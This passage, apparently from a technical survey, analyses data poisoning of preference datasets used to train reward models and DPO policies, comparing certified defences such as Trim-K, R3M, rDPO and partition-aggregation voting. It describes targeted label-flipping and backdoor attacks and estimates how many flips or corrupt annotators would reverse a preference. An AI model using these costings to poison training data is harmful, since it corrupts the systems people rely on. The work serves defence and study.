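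Yang and colleagues created each target by picking labels at random and calculating the result of flipping them, then tested whether the algorithms could recover those flips. Every target was therefore reachable. The experiments show that the algorithms can find an attack known to exist, but not how often a harmful target is reachable. Seven flips out of 50 is also 14% of the labels, far more than the 1% in the hypothetical dataset.

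### Ruling out every attack with K flips

A developer can sometimes rule out every set of K flips without checking each one. To do this, they need an upper bound on the length of the sum of any K flip vectors. If the target gradient is longer than that bound by more than the allowed error, no set of K flips can reach the target.

Yang and colleagues give two such certificates. One uses the earlier limit of √K times the spectral norm. The other uses coherence μ and the length B of the longest flip vector, and limits the sum to

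B × √(K + μK(K − 1)).

With vectors of length 1 and a coherence of 0.807, 1,000 flips can add up to at most 898, which is only slightly tighter than the bound of 1,000 from adding their lengths. A large dataset probably contains at least two almost parallel feature differences, which would push coherence close to 1 and remove this improvement.

The developer can calculate all the limits and use the smallest. In the citation example, 10,000 feature differences point in exactly the same direction, so the spectral norm is at least 100 and the limit it gives for 1,000 flips is at least 3,162. Reversing the preference takes a gradient of 2,300, so this limit doesn't rule out the attack. But adding up the lengths gives a limit of 1,000, so the attack is impossible with 1,000 flips.

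The limits have to use the actual lengths of the flip vectors. In the Stanford experiments, Yang and colleagues didn't scale the feature vectors to length 1, and flip vectors could be up to 3.47 long with β at 1. Dividing by 2β would have overstated the minimum number of flips by about 70%. If the dataset may already contain K false labels, the developer also has to rule out 2K flips from the observed data, because it could take up to K flips to restore the clean labels and another K to carry out a different attack.

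### A minimum cost for each feared result

A developer can estimate a range for the number of labels an attacker must flip to force each result the developer fears. They choose target weights, for example by training a reward model on labels that favor the harmful behavior, and calculate the gradient of their own data at those weights. The certificates and the linear program give a lower bound on the number of flips needed, and any attack that the greedy algorithm finds gives an upper bound.

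Reversing the citation preference takes 2,301 flipped labels. Twelve annotators with 200 labels each could supply them if they chose their own comparisons. With random assignment, each annotator would see about 20 comparisons about citations and could flip only the 15 or so in which the citation should win, so the attacker would need about 158 of the 500 annotators.

The range applies only to targets on the developer's list. The later defence by Yang and colleagues avoids this limitation because it needs a value for K but no list of targets.

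Requiring an exact target can also greatly overstate how hard an attack is. In the two-feature example, suppose the attacker only wants the briefer of two equally polite responses to lose. Flipping the first label is enough, giving weights of (−0.11, 0.69). Both exact targets also made the briefer response lose, but one took two flips and the other was impossible to reach. An attacker who wants one harmful ranking can accept any weights that produce it, while a full target policy fixes every preference at once.

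To find how many flips an attacker needs to force a particular ranking, the developer has to find the minimum over all the weights that produce it. For a linear reward with a weight penalty, the earlier certificates for single comparisons give a lower bound on this number. The first comparison in that table was certified for up to 1,874 flips, so any ranking that reverses it takes at least 1,875.

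An attacker who can't add enough poisoned data to reach exact target weights may still do nearly as much damage. Lu and colleagues chose weights that would cut a digit classifier's accuracy by 71 percentage points, and calculated that reaching them exactly would take 1.15 poisoned images for every clean one. With 0.1 poisoned images per clean one, their attack cut accuracy by 64 points.

Most of these minimum flip counts also assume fixed features. In a neural network, a developer can calculate the flip vectors only at one chosen set of target parameters. If no set of flips cancels the gradient there, training can't settle at exactly those parameters, but many others could produce the same harmful ranking. Kusaka and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an attacker facing trainable features has to match only one total instead of one for each feature, so the attack could need far fewer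 flips. They think this case is probably too pessimistic, because real training may never find the features it requires.

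## Training so that limited corruption has limited effect

A developer can also change the training method so that false labels do less harm, but no method can remove all the harm. Suppose 55% of people prefer response A to response B, and an attacker switches 5% of all the labels on that pair from A to B. The labels now split evenly. They would also split evenly if 45% preferred A and the attacker switched 5% from B to A. The true margin, in log-odds, is 0.20 in the first case and −0.20 in the second. An estimate of 0 is therefore off by 0.20 in both cases, and any other estimate is off by more in one of them.

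This unavoidable error depends on the fraction of labels that are corrupted, ε. Near an even split, each 1% of corrupted labels adds about 0.04 to the error. Collecting more data reduces the error due to chance, but it doesn't reduce the unavoidable error if the attacker still controls the same fraction of labels.

Preferences that are nearly tied are the easiest to reverse. In *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis*, Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues (2023) calculate the smallest share of the data an attacker must change to alter a consensus ranking by a given amount. In one example with four items, changing less than 5% of the data reversed more than half of the pairs. They make rankings more robust by allowing ties. If a developer declared a winner only when a response received more than 55% of the labels, an attacker who controlled 5% of them could turn a real preference into a tie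 but could never make the less popular response win.

The error can be much larger when the attacker concentrates on one topic. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies agents that learn from a fixed record of actions and rewards. It proves that no algorithm can reliably keep its error below the order of dHε, where d is the number of features and H is the number of steps in a task. The factor d appears because an attacker can use all the corruption on one of d separate tasks. If the hypothetical dataset covered 100 topics equally, 1,000 flips could reverse every label on one of them.

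*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) gives an algorithm that nearly matches this kind of limit. If the total corruption is at most about the square root of the number of records (about 316 for 100,000 records, ignoring constants), the algorithm's error is of the same order as without an attack. But this guarantee describes overall performance. The chatbot attack by Wu and colleagues needed only about 90 flips among 30,000 comparisons to fully promote its target, which is below the square root of about 173.

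### Removing the comparisons that matter most

Yang and colleagues' Trim-K method for robust DPO removes the comparisons that an attacker could use most effectively. It gives each comparison an impact score, β times the length of its feature difference, then drops the K comparisons with the highest scores and trains on the rest. Flipping labels doesn't change these scores, so the developer can calculate them from the observed data. Unlike a filter, Trim-K doesn't try to identify false labels.

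The bound adds the bias that trimming causes on clean data to the effect of any surviving flips. If S is the sum of the K highest scores and c is the highest score that remains, the gradient differs from that of ordinary DPO on clean labels by at most

(Kc + S) / N + Kc / (N − K).

The first term bounds the clean-data bias, which arises because the removed comparisons no longer affect the weights and the remaining ones count for slightly more. The second assumes that all K flips remain in the data and shift the weights in the same direction.

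In the hypothetical dataset, suppose β is 1, the 1,000 highest scores average 1.2 and the next is 1.0. Without a defense, 1,000 flips can shift the gradient by at most 0.012. Trim-K reduces the effect of surviving flips to 0.010, but the clean-data bias could add 0.022, for a total of 0.032, nearly three times the limit without a defense.

The bias term is always at least S/N, the limit for ordinary DPO, so the formula can never show that trimming beats doing nothing, whatever numbers are used. Trimming helps when the removed comparisons pull the weights in much the same way as the rest, because the actual bias is then far below its limit. A developer can't measure that bias exactly without clean labels.

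Yang and colleagues bound how far the weights move by dividing the gradient bound by the curvature of the loss in its flattest direction. Half the square of this bound is a bound on the policy's KL divergence from the clean policy. With the scores above and 384 features, as in their main experiments, the curvature is at most about 0.00065, so the bound on the weights' movement is at least 49, which is too loose to be useful. A weight penalty adds curvature, but it also adds bias.

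Soft-Trim-K keeps every comparison but gives those in the top K less weight. The comparison ranked r gets a weight of

e^(−(K + 1 − r) / τ),

and every comparison below the top K keeps a weight of 1. A very small τ gives almost the same result as Trim-K, and a very large one gives ordinary DPO. In the main tests, the highest-ranked comparison kept 9% of its weight, one halfway down the top K kept 30%, and one at the cutoff kept nearly all of it. This preserves more honest information but also leaves the attacker some influence over the top K, so neither method has the better bound in every case.

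Both guarantees require K to be at least the true number of flips. They also don't cover replaced or injected comparisons, because an attacker who writes the texts can influence the scores.

### Tests with 30% of labels flipped

Yang and colleagues tested these methods on 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with 48,000 labels flipped. They describe this as a severe stress test, not an estimate of how common attacks are. For each method, they measured the KL divergence between the resulting policy and the policy that ordinary DPO learned from clean labels.

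One attack flipped the 48,000 comparisons with the highest impact scores. Trim-K reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018, and Soft-Trim-K reduced it to 0.064. This is the ideal case for Trim-K because the attacker and the defender use the same ranking, so trimming removes every false label. Applying Trim-K to clean data also gave a divergence of 0.018, so the remaining divergence comes entirely from discarding 30% of the data.

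The targeted attack was much harder to resist. It used the greedy algorithm from their earlier work to choose flips that would push the policy toward a specific target. Trim-K removed only 42% of those flips, and it also removed honest comparisons. The divergence rose from 0.289 with no defense to 0.335 with Trim-K.

Trimming helped a little when combined with a weight penalty. The penalty alone reduced the divergence to 0.1296. Adding Trim-K reduced it further to 0.1176, and adding Soft-Trim-K instead reduced it to 0.1232. Most of the protection therefore came from the penalty, but the impact ranking also contributed something. Removing the same number of comparisons at random gave an average divergence 0.009 higher than Trim-K, which did better in all ten trials.

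### When trimming costs more than it saves

If a developer prepares for 48,000 flips and there are none, Trim-K produces a divergence of 0.018 for no benefit, compared with 0.007 for Soft-Trim-K.

In the smaller tests on three datasets, trimming without a penalty never helped against the targeted attack. With 5% of labels flipped, it left the divergence unchanged on one dataset and raised it on the other two. With 30% flipped, it raised the divergence on all three. Adding trimming to a penalty made almost no difference at 5%, and at 30% the largest improvement was a drop in divergence from 0.043 to 0.039. These attacks were all larger than the 1% in the hypothetical dataset, where trimming would have even less damage to undo.

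Yang and colleagues also tested what happens when K is wrong. They flipped 20% of the labels and let the defender assume anything from 0% to 32%. Without a penalty, a higher K generally made the policy worse. When they chose the K that performed best on held-out comparisons, only 15 of the 36 choices were at least 20%. A developer who picks K by performance may therefore set it too low and lose the guarantee. This method also needs the clean policy for comparison, which a real developer wouldn't have.

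Results were similar for a neural network with eight hidden units trained on frozen features. With 30% of labels flipped, trimming alone raised the divergence from 0.213 to 0.297, but adding trimming to a penalty reduced the divergence from 0.141 to 0.115. Recalculating the scores during training reduced it further, to 0.106. The proof doesn't apply to this network because the effect of each flip changes as the network learns.

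### Corruption-robust offline learning

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, allow a stronger attacker, who can inspect the dataset and rewrite up to a fraction ε of its records, including the texts. They also leave out a fraction ε of the data when training the reward model, but they drop the comparisons that fit worst. Their algorithm fits the weights, keeps the comparisons whose labels are most probable under those weights, and repeats until the fit stops improving. When the data are less complete, the method also chooses a policy pessimistically, looking for one that does well under the least favorable reward in a range around the estimate.

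These training methods guarantee a limit on how far the policy's expected reward can fall below that of the best policy. The limit depends on coverage, meaning how thoroughly the comparisons test the relevant features. Uniform coverage requires the comparisons to test every direction in feature space. Weaker coverage conditions mainly concern what the best policy would do.

| Coverage condition | Growth with ε | Value at ε = 1% | Value at ε = 0.1% |
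|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform coverage | ε × e^√log(1/ε) | 0.086 | 0.014 |
| Bounded generalized coverage ratio | √ε | 0.10 | 0.032 |
| Low relative condition number | ε^(1/4), for small ε | 0.32 | 0.18 |

Mandal and colleagues describe the first rate as nearly proportional to ε, which is close to the best possible. At 1% corruption, though, it is only slightly better than √ε, and it becomes much better only at far lower corruption levels.

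These values leave out multipliers that can be huge. The √ε guarantee also grows with d^(3/2), which is about 7,500 for 384 features. Under the paper's assumptions, a single-step reward with that many features always lies between about −20 and 20. Unless the hidden constants are tiny, the guarantee at 1% corruption allows a loss larger than any that could occur. The method for low relative condition number is also impractical at this size, since it would need about 8 × 10^18 runs of another learning algorithm if the hidden constant is 1. These results show how damage grows with corruption, but they don't give a developer a usable limit for a particular dataset.

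Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, extend the work to several agents with different preferences. Their error bounds again scale as nearly ε under uniform coverage and √ε under a weaker condition. They assume linear rewards partly because they know of no corruption-robust way to fit preference models outside the generalized linear family, which includes the Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward. So this approach doesn't yet cover a reward model whose whole network is trained.

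Another guarantee assumes that the attacker can't concentrate changes on a few responses. *CURATRON* (Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula, 2024) recovers an accurate ranking of responses if the attacker changes only a limited number of comparison results for each one. For the Bradley-Terry model, the guarantee holds only if the attacker changes fewer than one result in 1,024, even in the best case. The method also needs many comparisons among the same responses, whereas a typical preference dataset has only a few responses to each prompt.

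### An error term for every comparison

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, keep all the comparisons but let the model explain some labels as errors. Their method, R3M, adds an error term to each comparison's margin m and charges a price ρ for every unit of it. The price keeps most error terms at zero. For a given margin, the best error term is

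max(log(1/ρ − 1) − m, 0).

In effect, R3M limits how strongly any comparison can pull on its margin. Suppose ρ is 0.3 and the model gives A a margin of 1 over B. A label for A pulls with a strength of 0.27, as in ordinary training. A label for B would normally pull with a strength of 0.73, but R3M limits it to 0.3.

This helps as long as most labels on similar comparisons are honest. In the earlier medical example, the attack left 380 labels in favor of the target-like responses and 20 against, so the 20 honest labels would look like the errors. Mandal and colleagues' method of dropping poorly fitting comparisons has the same weakness.

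Bukharin and colleagues prove that the average squared error in the margins is at most

(4 / γ²) × (4s / n + C × M / n),

where s is the number of corrupted labels, n is the number of comparisons, M is the number of rewards to estimate and C is a constant. The value of γ depends on the size of the rewards and errors but never exceeds 1/4. With 1% corruption, the first part alone is at least 2.56, which allows a typical margin error of 1.6. That is more than enough to overturn a lead of 1. They conclude that R3M can be as accurate as training on clean data, but this requires the corrupted share to shrink toward zero as the dataset grows.

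The proof also doesn't show that the error terms help. It adds a penalty of 1/n per unit of error term to the average loss. Raising an error term by one unit always lowers the average loss by less than 1/n, so every error term stays at zero and R3M becomes ordinary Bradley-Terry training. In practice, R3M uses a smaller penalty, which the proof doesn't cover.

The experiments give better evidence for R3M. On three simulated robots with several kinds of wrong labels, R3M had a higher average score than ordinary training in 26 of 27 settings. The hardest settings flipped the labels on the pairs with the clearest differences. With about a quarter of the labels wrong, R3M raised the HalfCheetah robot's score from 9% to 21% of what it achieved with the true reward, which is still poor.

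They also added R3M to DPO and trained Llama-2 7B on two public datasets. Using Claude 3 as the judge, they measured how often each policy beat the starting model. Adding R3M raised the win rate from 59.9% to 64.1% on dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summaries. Each test used only 800 prompts, so these differences are suggestive but not conclusive. When they deliberately corrupted the language data, they flipped labels at random, so the tests don't show how well R3M would work against an attacker who chooses which labels to flip.

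### Training for the worst nearby distribution

Distributionally robust training prepares a model for data that differ from the training set. The developer defines a set of distributions close to the observed one, then minimizes the loss under the worst of them. WDPO and KLDPO are versions of DPO that do this. WDPO measures closeness by how far the examples would have to move to turn one distribution into another. KLDPO measures it by KL divergence and gives more weight to comparisons with high loss.

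*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) sets separate allowances for changes in the mix of user groups, in the questions each group asks, and in the labels people within a group give. This suits a developer who expects the model's users to differ from its annotators.

This approach protects against poisoning only if the set includes the clean data. A set built by reweighting records doesn't include it when the only record of a comparison has the wrong label, because changing the record's weight doesn't correct the label. TPO does allow labels to change, but it limits the probability of reversal for each comparison. A limit of 1% doesn't cover an attacker who picks 300 comparisons and reverses their labels with certainty.

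If the set includes the clean data, the average loss on that data can't exceed the worst-case loss. This limit still doesn't protect a narrow topic, such as the 400 medical comparisons, because so few comparisons barely affect the average.

Jian and Yang prove that, as the dataset grows, the trained weights approach those that TPO would learn from unlimited data. Their bound on the error shrinks with the fourth root of the smallest group's size, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. But if an attacker poisons 1% of the data no matter how large the dataset gets, the weights approach those that TPO would learn from unlimited data with 1% poisoned.

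*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) extends robust training to rankings of several responses. The benefit was largest when there were severe errors at the top of the ranking. The paper also compares the guarantees of several methods, with rates such as ε^(−2) and ε^(−4). ε is the training algorithm's target accuracy, not the fraction of corrupted data, so a better rate means more efficient training, not more resistance to poisoning.

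### Random noise and chosen corruption

Some methods guarantee good results only when labels are wrong by chance. rDPO, for example, assumes that every label has the same known probability q of being flipped. It replaces the usual loss with

((1 − q) × loss for the recorded label − q × loss for the opposite label) / (1 − 2q).

The corrected loss, averaged over random flips, equals the loss on clean labels. But the correction also multiplies the effect of each flip on the gradient by 1 / (1 − 2q), which is 2.5 when the flip rate q is 30%. An attacker can choose flips that push in the same direction, and the correction then amplifies their combined effect instead of cancelling it.

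Yang and colleagues compared these methods in their main experiment under three attacks that each flipped 30% of the labels. The table gives each policy's divergence from the clean policy, so lower is better. Dr.DPO, another robust version of DPO, gives less weight to comparisons that the model fits badly.

| Method | No attack | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
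| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Weight penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr.DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
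| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

rDPO did best against random flips and worst against the targeted attack, so a developer who tested only random flips would choose it. Under the targeted attack, its divergence was almost four times that of ordinary DPO. WDPO and KLDPO did best against that attack, although neither has a guarantee against flips chosen by an attacker. They also moved the policy almost as far with no attack, so much of their apparent stability reflects a shift that occurs whether or not the data is poisoned. The targeted results come from a single attack on one dataset, and the ranking could change with another target.

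### Attackers who adapt as data arrive

Trim-K's guarantee covers attackers who know about the defense, but only if they choose their flips before training starts. When a chatbot keeps learning from its users, an attacker can watch how the model responds and adjust their next rating. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) developed a certificate for this case.

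The certificate applies when each new record comes from the attacker with a fixed probability. The attacker sees every previous update and can submit any record within a stated limit, such as a maximum feature-vector length of 1. Under these assumptions, the certificate bounds the attacker's long-run average success, whatever strategy they use.

Suppose a system keeps a running score, x, and each new rating moves it 1% of the way toward that rating. Honest users always give 0, while the attacker supplies 1% of ratings and can give anything up to 1. Now track a second quantity equal to 100x. At each step, its expected change is

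−x + 0.01 × the attacker's rating.

Adding x to this leaves 0.01 times the attacker's rating, which is at most 0.01. Since 100x can't keep rising forever, its average change over a long period is zero. The average of x is therefore at most 0.01, however the attacker times the ratings.

Bose and colleagues prove that this argument works for any learning rule and any choice of second quantity, though a poor choice gives a loose limit. For linear classifiers, they choose a quadratic function of the weights, using an optimizer to find the function that gives the lowest limit. They can then compare the certificates for different learning rates and weight penalties, and choose a combination that balances accuracy on clean data with robustness.

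One experiment computed certificates, which are upper limits on the damage an attacker can do, for a reward model trained on HelpSteer. This dataset contains responses rated for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. A frozen language model turned each prompt and response into features, and a linear model used them to predict the rating. Both the certificates and simulated attacks showed that the model was vulnerable under some settings. Other settings gave lower certificates, meaning that even a perfect attacker could do less damage.

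The experiment used ratings of single responses, not comparisons, and a simpler loss than the Bradley-Terry model's. The method might extend to comparisons fairly easily, since a linear model can use the difference between two responses' feature vectors in place of a single feature vector. Extending it to deep networks would be much harder, and Bose and colleagues leave that to future work.

The certificate covers only a long-run average, so if the developer releases a copy of the model just after a successful burst of attacks, that copy could be worse than the average. The number of malicious records also varies. If the attacker has a 1% chance of supplying a malicious record at each of 100,000 updates, they would usually supply between about 940 and 1,060, but could supply more.

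### Comparing the guarantees

| Method | Main assumptions | What is guaranteed | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K | At most K flips, chosen before training; fixed features; training stays in a bounded region | Limits on how far the gradient, weights and policy move from clean DPO | Loses honest information; did poorly against the targeted attack without a penalty |
| Trimmed fitting by Mandal and colleagues | At most a fraction ε of records rewritten; linear rewards; adequate coverage | Loss of expected reward grows at a known rate with ε | Very large multipliers; one version needs an impractical amount of computing |
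| CURATRON | Few corrupted results for each response | An accurate ranking with high probability | Needs many comparisons among the same responses |
| R3M | Few corrupted labels, with errors of limited size | A limit on average squared margin error | Little extra computing, but may treat an honest minority as errors |
| WDPO, KLDPO and TPO | Future data lie within a chosen set around the training distribution | Low worst-case loss within that set, if training succeeds | No limit for K chosen flips; WDPO and KLDPO moved the policy even without an attack |
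| rDPO | Independent random flips at a known rate | The correct loss on average | Amplifies chosen flips |
| Certificate by Bose and colleagues | Each record is malicious with a fixed probability; linear model | A limit on long-run average loss, even if the attacker adapts | Doesn't limit temporary harm or cover deep networks |

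## Certifying choices with separately trained reward models

Most of the guarantees so far need a linear reward or fixed features. To certify the choices of deep reward models, a developer can split the preference comparisons into parts that don't overlap, train one reward model on each part, and let the models vote on which of two responses is better. A false label can then affect only one vote. Researchers call this method partition aggregation.

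Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proved a guarantee of this kind for image classifiers. Suppose W models vote for response A and L vote for response B. At worst, a corrupted part takes one vote from A and gives it to B, which cuts A's lead by two. After an attacker corrupts k parts, A's lead is at least W − L − 2k, so A still wins if

W − L ≥ 2k + 1.

If the developer has decided in advance that A wins ties, a lead of 2k is enough.

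The proof allows for the worst case, in which a single false label reverses the vote of the reward model trained on it. It therefore holds for networks of any size, for any loss function, and for injected comparisons as well as flipped labels. This assumption is very pessimistic, because one false label among thousands will rarely reverse a model's vote.

The developer can calculate the certificate from data that may already contain poison, as with the bound for a linear reward. The certificate also applies to backdoors, because the developer calculates it for the exact prompt received, including any trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that applying it to backdoors assumes the trigger wouldn't work on models trained on clean data.

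### Nine comparisons or nine annotators

Splitting the hypothetical dataset into 50 parts puts 2,000 comparisons in each. Suppose 35 of the 50 reward models choose A and 15 choose B. A's lead is 20, so the certificate covers k = 9.

If the developer split the data by comparison, the guarantee covers only nine corrupted comparisons, and the attacker has 1,000. Those are spread over all 50 parts, about 20 in each, so the attacker could have corrupted every model. Even a unanimous vote would cover only 24 comparisons. To cover 1,000 when 70% of the models choose A, the developer would need just over 5,000 parts, each with about 20 comparisons, which is too few for a reward model to learn much.

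The developer could instead split the data by annotator, giving each part all the comparisons from ten people. The parts are the same size as before, but the certificate now covers up to nine corrupted annotators, and the attacker controls five. The certificate holds regardless of how many comparisons those five label, which ones they receive, or whether they also write the responses.

| Vote | Largest k | Comparisons covered if split by comparison | Comparisons covered if split by annotator |
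|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 0 | 24 | 24 | 4,800 |
| 35 to 15 | 9 | 9 | 1,800 |
| 31 to 19 | 5 | 5 | 1,000 |
| 28 to 22 | 2 | 2 | 400 |

Against five annotators, a vote of 31 to 19 is enough.

The same approach works for larger groups. If one agency supplied 100 of the 500 annotators and the developer scattered them at random, a dishonest supervisor at the agency could corrupt about 45 of the 50 parts. If the developer kept the agency's annotators together in ten parts, the supervisor could corrupt only those ten, and a choice that won 36 to 14 would still win. With five AI judges and one part for each, a choice that won four to one would still win if one judge were compromised. Splitting the data doesn't help if one judge labeled everything, or if the attacker can edit the stored file.

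### Keeping the parts separate

The rule that assigns items to parts can depend only on the item itself. If the developer assigned annotators in the order they signed up, one extra account could move everyone after it into a different part and change every model. Levine and Feizi use a hash function, which always turns the same item into the same number. Hashing account names works for annotators, but the parts are uneven. With 500 annotators and 50 parts, the smallest part would probably have about four people and the largest about 17. If the attacker can bribe existing annotators but can't add accounts, the developer can divide a fixed list into equal groups instead.

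A developer who splits the data by comparison should use a rule that ignores the label. Levine and Feizi count an altered record as two changes, one removal and one addition, because the old and new versions may belong to different parts. If the rule uses only the texts, a comparison whose label is flipped stays in the same part and counts as one change. Some files record the label by listing the preferred response first, so the developer has to put the two responses into a fixed order before hashing them.

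Training also has to be repeatable, so that the same part always produces the same model. Levine and Feizi sort the records in each part and fix the random seed. They use a different seed for each part, which makes the models less likely to share mistakes.

No other step may pass information between parts. Levine and Feizi had to correct existing code that scaled the images using averages from the whole training set, because a poisoned image could have affected every model through those averages. There are many ways to make the same mistake with preference data. Dropping annotators who disagree with everyone else, or tuning the training settings on all the labels, lets one annotator influence several parts. So does replacing three people's votes with their majority, unless all three people belong to the same part.

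### Certificates that count users

Published certificates of this type exist for other systems. In *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, Cao, Jia and Gong (2021) developed one for federated learning, in which many phones or organizations train a model together without sharing their data. They trained models on random subsets of the participants and took a vote. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they certified the correct answer for 88% of test images with 20 malicious participants out of 1,000.

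Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *FLCert*, also tested a version that hashes user IDs to divide participants into separate groups. With 500 groups, it certified the correct answer for 81% of MNIST images when 100 of the 1,000 participants were malicious. They explain that earlier certificates fail here because they count training examples, and one participant can poison any number of their own examples. They also prove that nobody can improve on their guarantee without making assumptions about the training method.

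*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measures an attack on a recommender system by the number of fake users, each of whom can rate any number of items. The method trains many recommenders on random subsets of users, has them vote on what to recommend, and guarantees that at least a certain number of the recommended items will stay the same. The guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, which the developer sets in advance, because the method estimates the vote from a sample of the possible subsets. The calculation also starts from clean ratings, which a developer who suspects the data is already poisoned doesn't have.

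The proof for separate groups also applies to annotators without change. But none of these studies trained reward models on preference comparisons, so they don't show how often 50 reward models would agree by the necessary margin.

### Bounding a margin with the median

A vote certifies only which response wins. To limit how far the reward margin can move, the developer can use the median of the models' margins. The average wouldn't work, since a single corrupted model could output a margin of a million. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) uses the median to certify numerical predictions, and the same argument applies to margins.

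When the 50 clean margins are sorted from lowest to highest, the median is halfway between the 25th and the 26th. If an attacker corrupts k models to push the median up, at most k margins change. At least 25 + k of the clean margins were no higher than the one in position 25 + k, so at least 25 margins are still no higher than that value after the attack. The new 25th margin therefore can't exceed the old one in position 25 + k, and by the same reasoning the new 26th can't exceed the old one in position 26 + k. The median can move up by at most k places in the original order, and the same limit applies if the attacker pushes it down.

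Suppose the margins follow a bell curve with an average of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 1. Then about 15 of the 50 are negative, which matches the vote of 35 to 15.

| Corrupted parts | Lowest possible median | Highest possible median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.78 |
| 9 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| 20 | −0.76 | 1.81 |
| 25 | No limit | No limit |

Five malicious annotators can move this margin by about 0.25. If the models agreed more closely, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the same five could move it by only 0.05.

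Votes and median margins compare two responses at a time, so the results can form a cycle. If one model ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. A developer who needs a score for every response can have each model compare each response with one fixed reference response to the same prompt, then use the median margin as the score. A is certain to score higher than B if A's lowest possible score is above B's highest. This test is often harder to pass than the direct vote.

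### Certificates for generated text

Ghitu and Wicker, in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, apply partition voting to language models by having the models vote on each output token. They distinguish two guarantees. Stability means no attack within the budget can change the output, while validity means no such attack can produce a particular harmful output. A developer worried about one dangerous instruction may need only validity, because an answer that starts with "To" instead of "You" may be just as harmless.

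The Targeted Partition Aggregation algorithm calculates how many votes an attacker has to change to make a chosen target win. Suppose 20 models give three harmless tokens eight, seven and five votes, and a harmful token gets none. Changing one vote could change the winner, so there is no stability guarantee. But if the harmful token loses ties, the attacker has to change six votes to make it win, so validity holds against five changed votes.

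This distinction disappears when reward models choose between two responses, because changing the winner always means making the other response win. Targeted certification could help if the models voted among many candidates, such as the 32 responses per prompt in the best-of-N experiments described earlier.

Ghitu and Wicker tested three small language models on the HH-RLHF preference dataset. They split the dataset into 20 parts and trained a policy on each part with DPO, so these results concern policies that vote on tokens, not reward models. The table gives the share of test prompts for which the guarantee covered the first token.

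| Model | Guarantee | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Stability | 94.6% | 70.2% | 45.5% |
| OLMo-1B | Validity | 100% | 99.1% | 54.8% |
| Gemma2-2B | Stability | 86.3% | 45.2% | 9.6% |
| Gemma2-2B | Validity | 100% | 98.5% | 26.2% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Stability | 91.8% | 67.4% | 22.5% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Validity | 100% | 95.6% | 38.6% |

With 20 parts, a simple vote can't certify stability beyond k = 9, and it certifies k = 9 only if the models are unanimous. In longer text, stability covered only about the first six tokens on average at k = 1, and half a token or less at k = 9. Adding a run-off between the leading tokens raised first-token stability at k = 9 to between 42% and 62%, but a run-off can't help when there are only two options.

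Another version, which certifies 100 prompts together, raised first-token validity at k = 9 to 93–99%. But this figure bounds how many of the 100 prompts a single attack can affect, so an attacker who targets only one prompt could still succeed.

These budgets are tiny compared with the dataset. HH-RLHF has about 160,000 training comparisons, so nine is less than 0.006% of it.

| System | Unit counted | Parts | Certified budget | Share of all units |
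|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF policies | Comparisons | 20 | At most 9 for stability | 0.006% |
| Tool-calling models | Training examples | 500 | 249 (median) | 0.5% |
| Digit classifier in *FLCert* | Participants | 500 | 100, for 81% of images | 10% |
| Hypothetical dataset, 35 to 15 vote | Comparisons | 50 | 9 | 0.009% |
| Hypothetical dataset, 35 to 15 vote | Annotators | 50 | 9 | 1.8% |

The tool-calling result comes from another experiment, in which models chose which external program to call. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on each. For the median test case, an attacker would have to corrupt at least 249 examples to make the models produce a different valid call. That is almost the maximum possible with 500 models voting, so the models must have agreed nearly unanimously. Their accuracy was 67%, compared with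 40% without fine-tuning, so many of the certified calls were probably wrong.

They also tested a practical attack from PoisonBench that makes a model mention a chosen subject, with about 10% of the preference data poisoned. Voting reduced the attack's success in all 24 combinations of model, subject and sampling temperature, including the fall from 48.9% to 5.7% mentioned earlier. The certificate doesn't explain this, because it covers nine poisoned comparisons and the attacker poisoned about 16,000. If the poison was evenly spread, each part of the data contained about 800 poisoned comparisons. Each voting model also trained for only 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model. The voting models may have learned the backdoor less well because they trained for less time, and the experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of voting.

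### Weaker models from smaller parts

Splitting the data into more parts allows a larger lead, but each model learns from less data. Levine and Feizi measured this tradeoff on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories. They compared models trained only on their own part with models that shared features learned from all the images without using the labels.

| Features | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
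|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 additions or removals |
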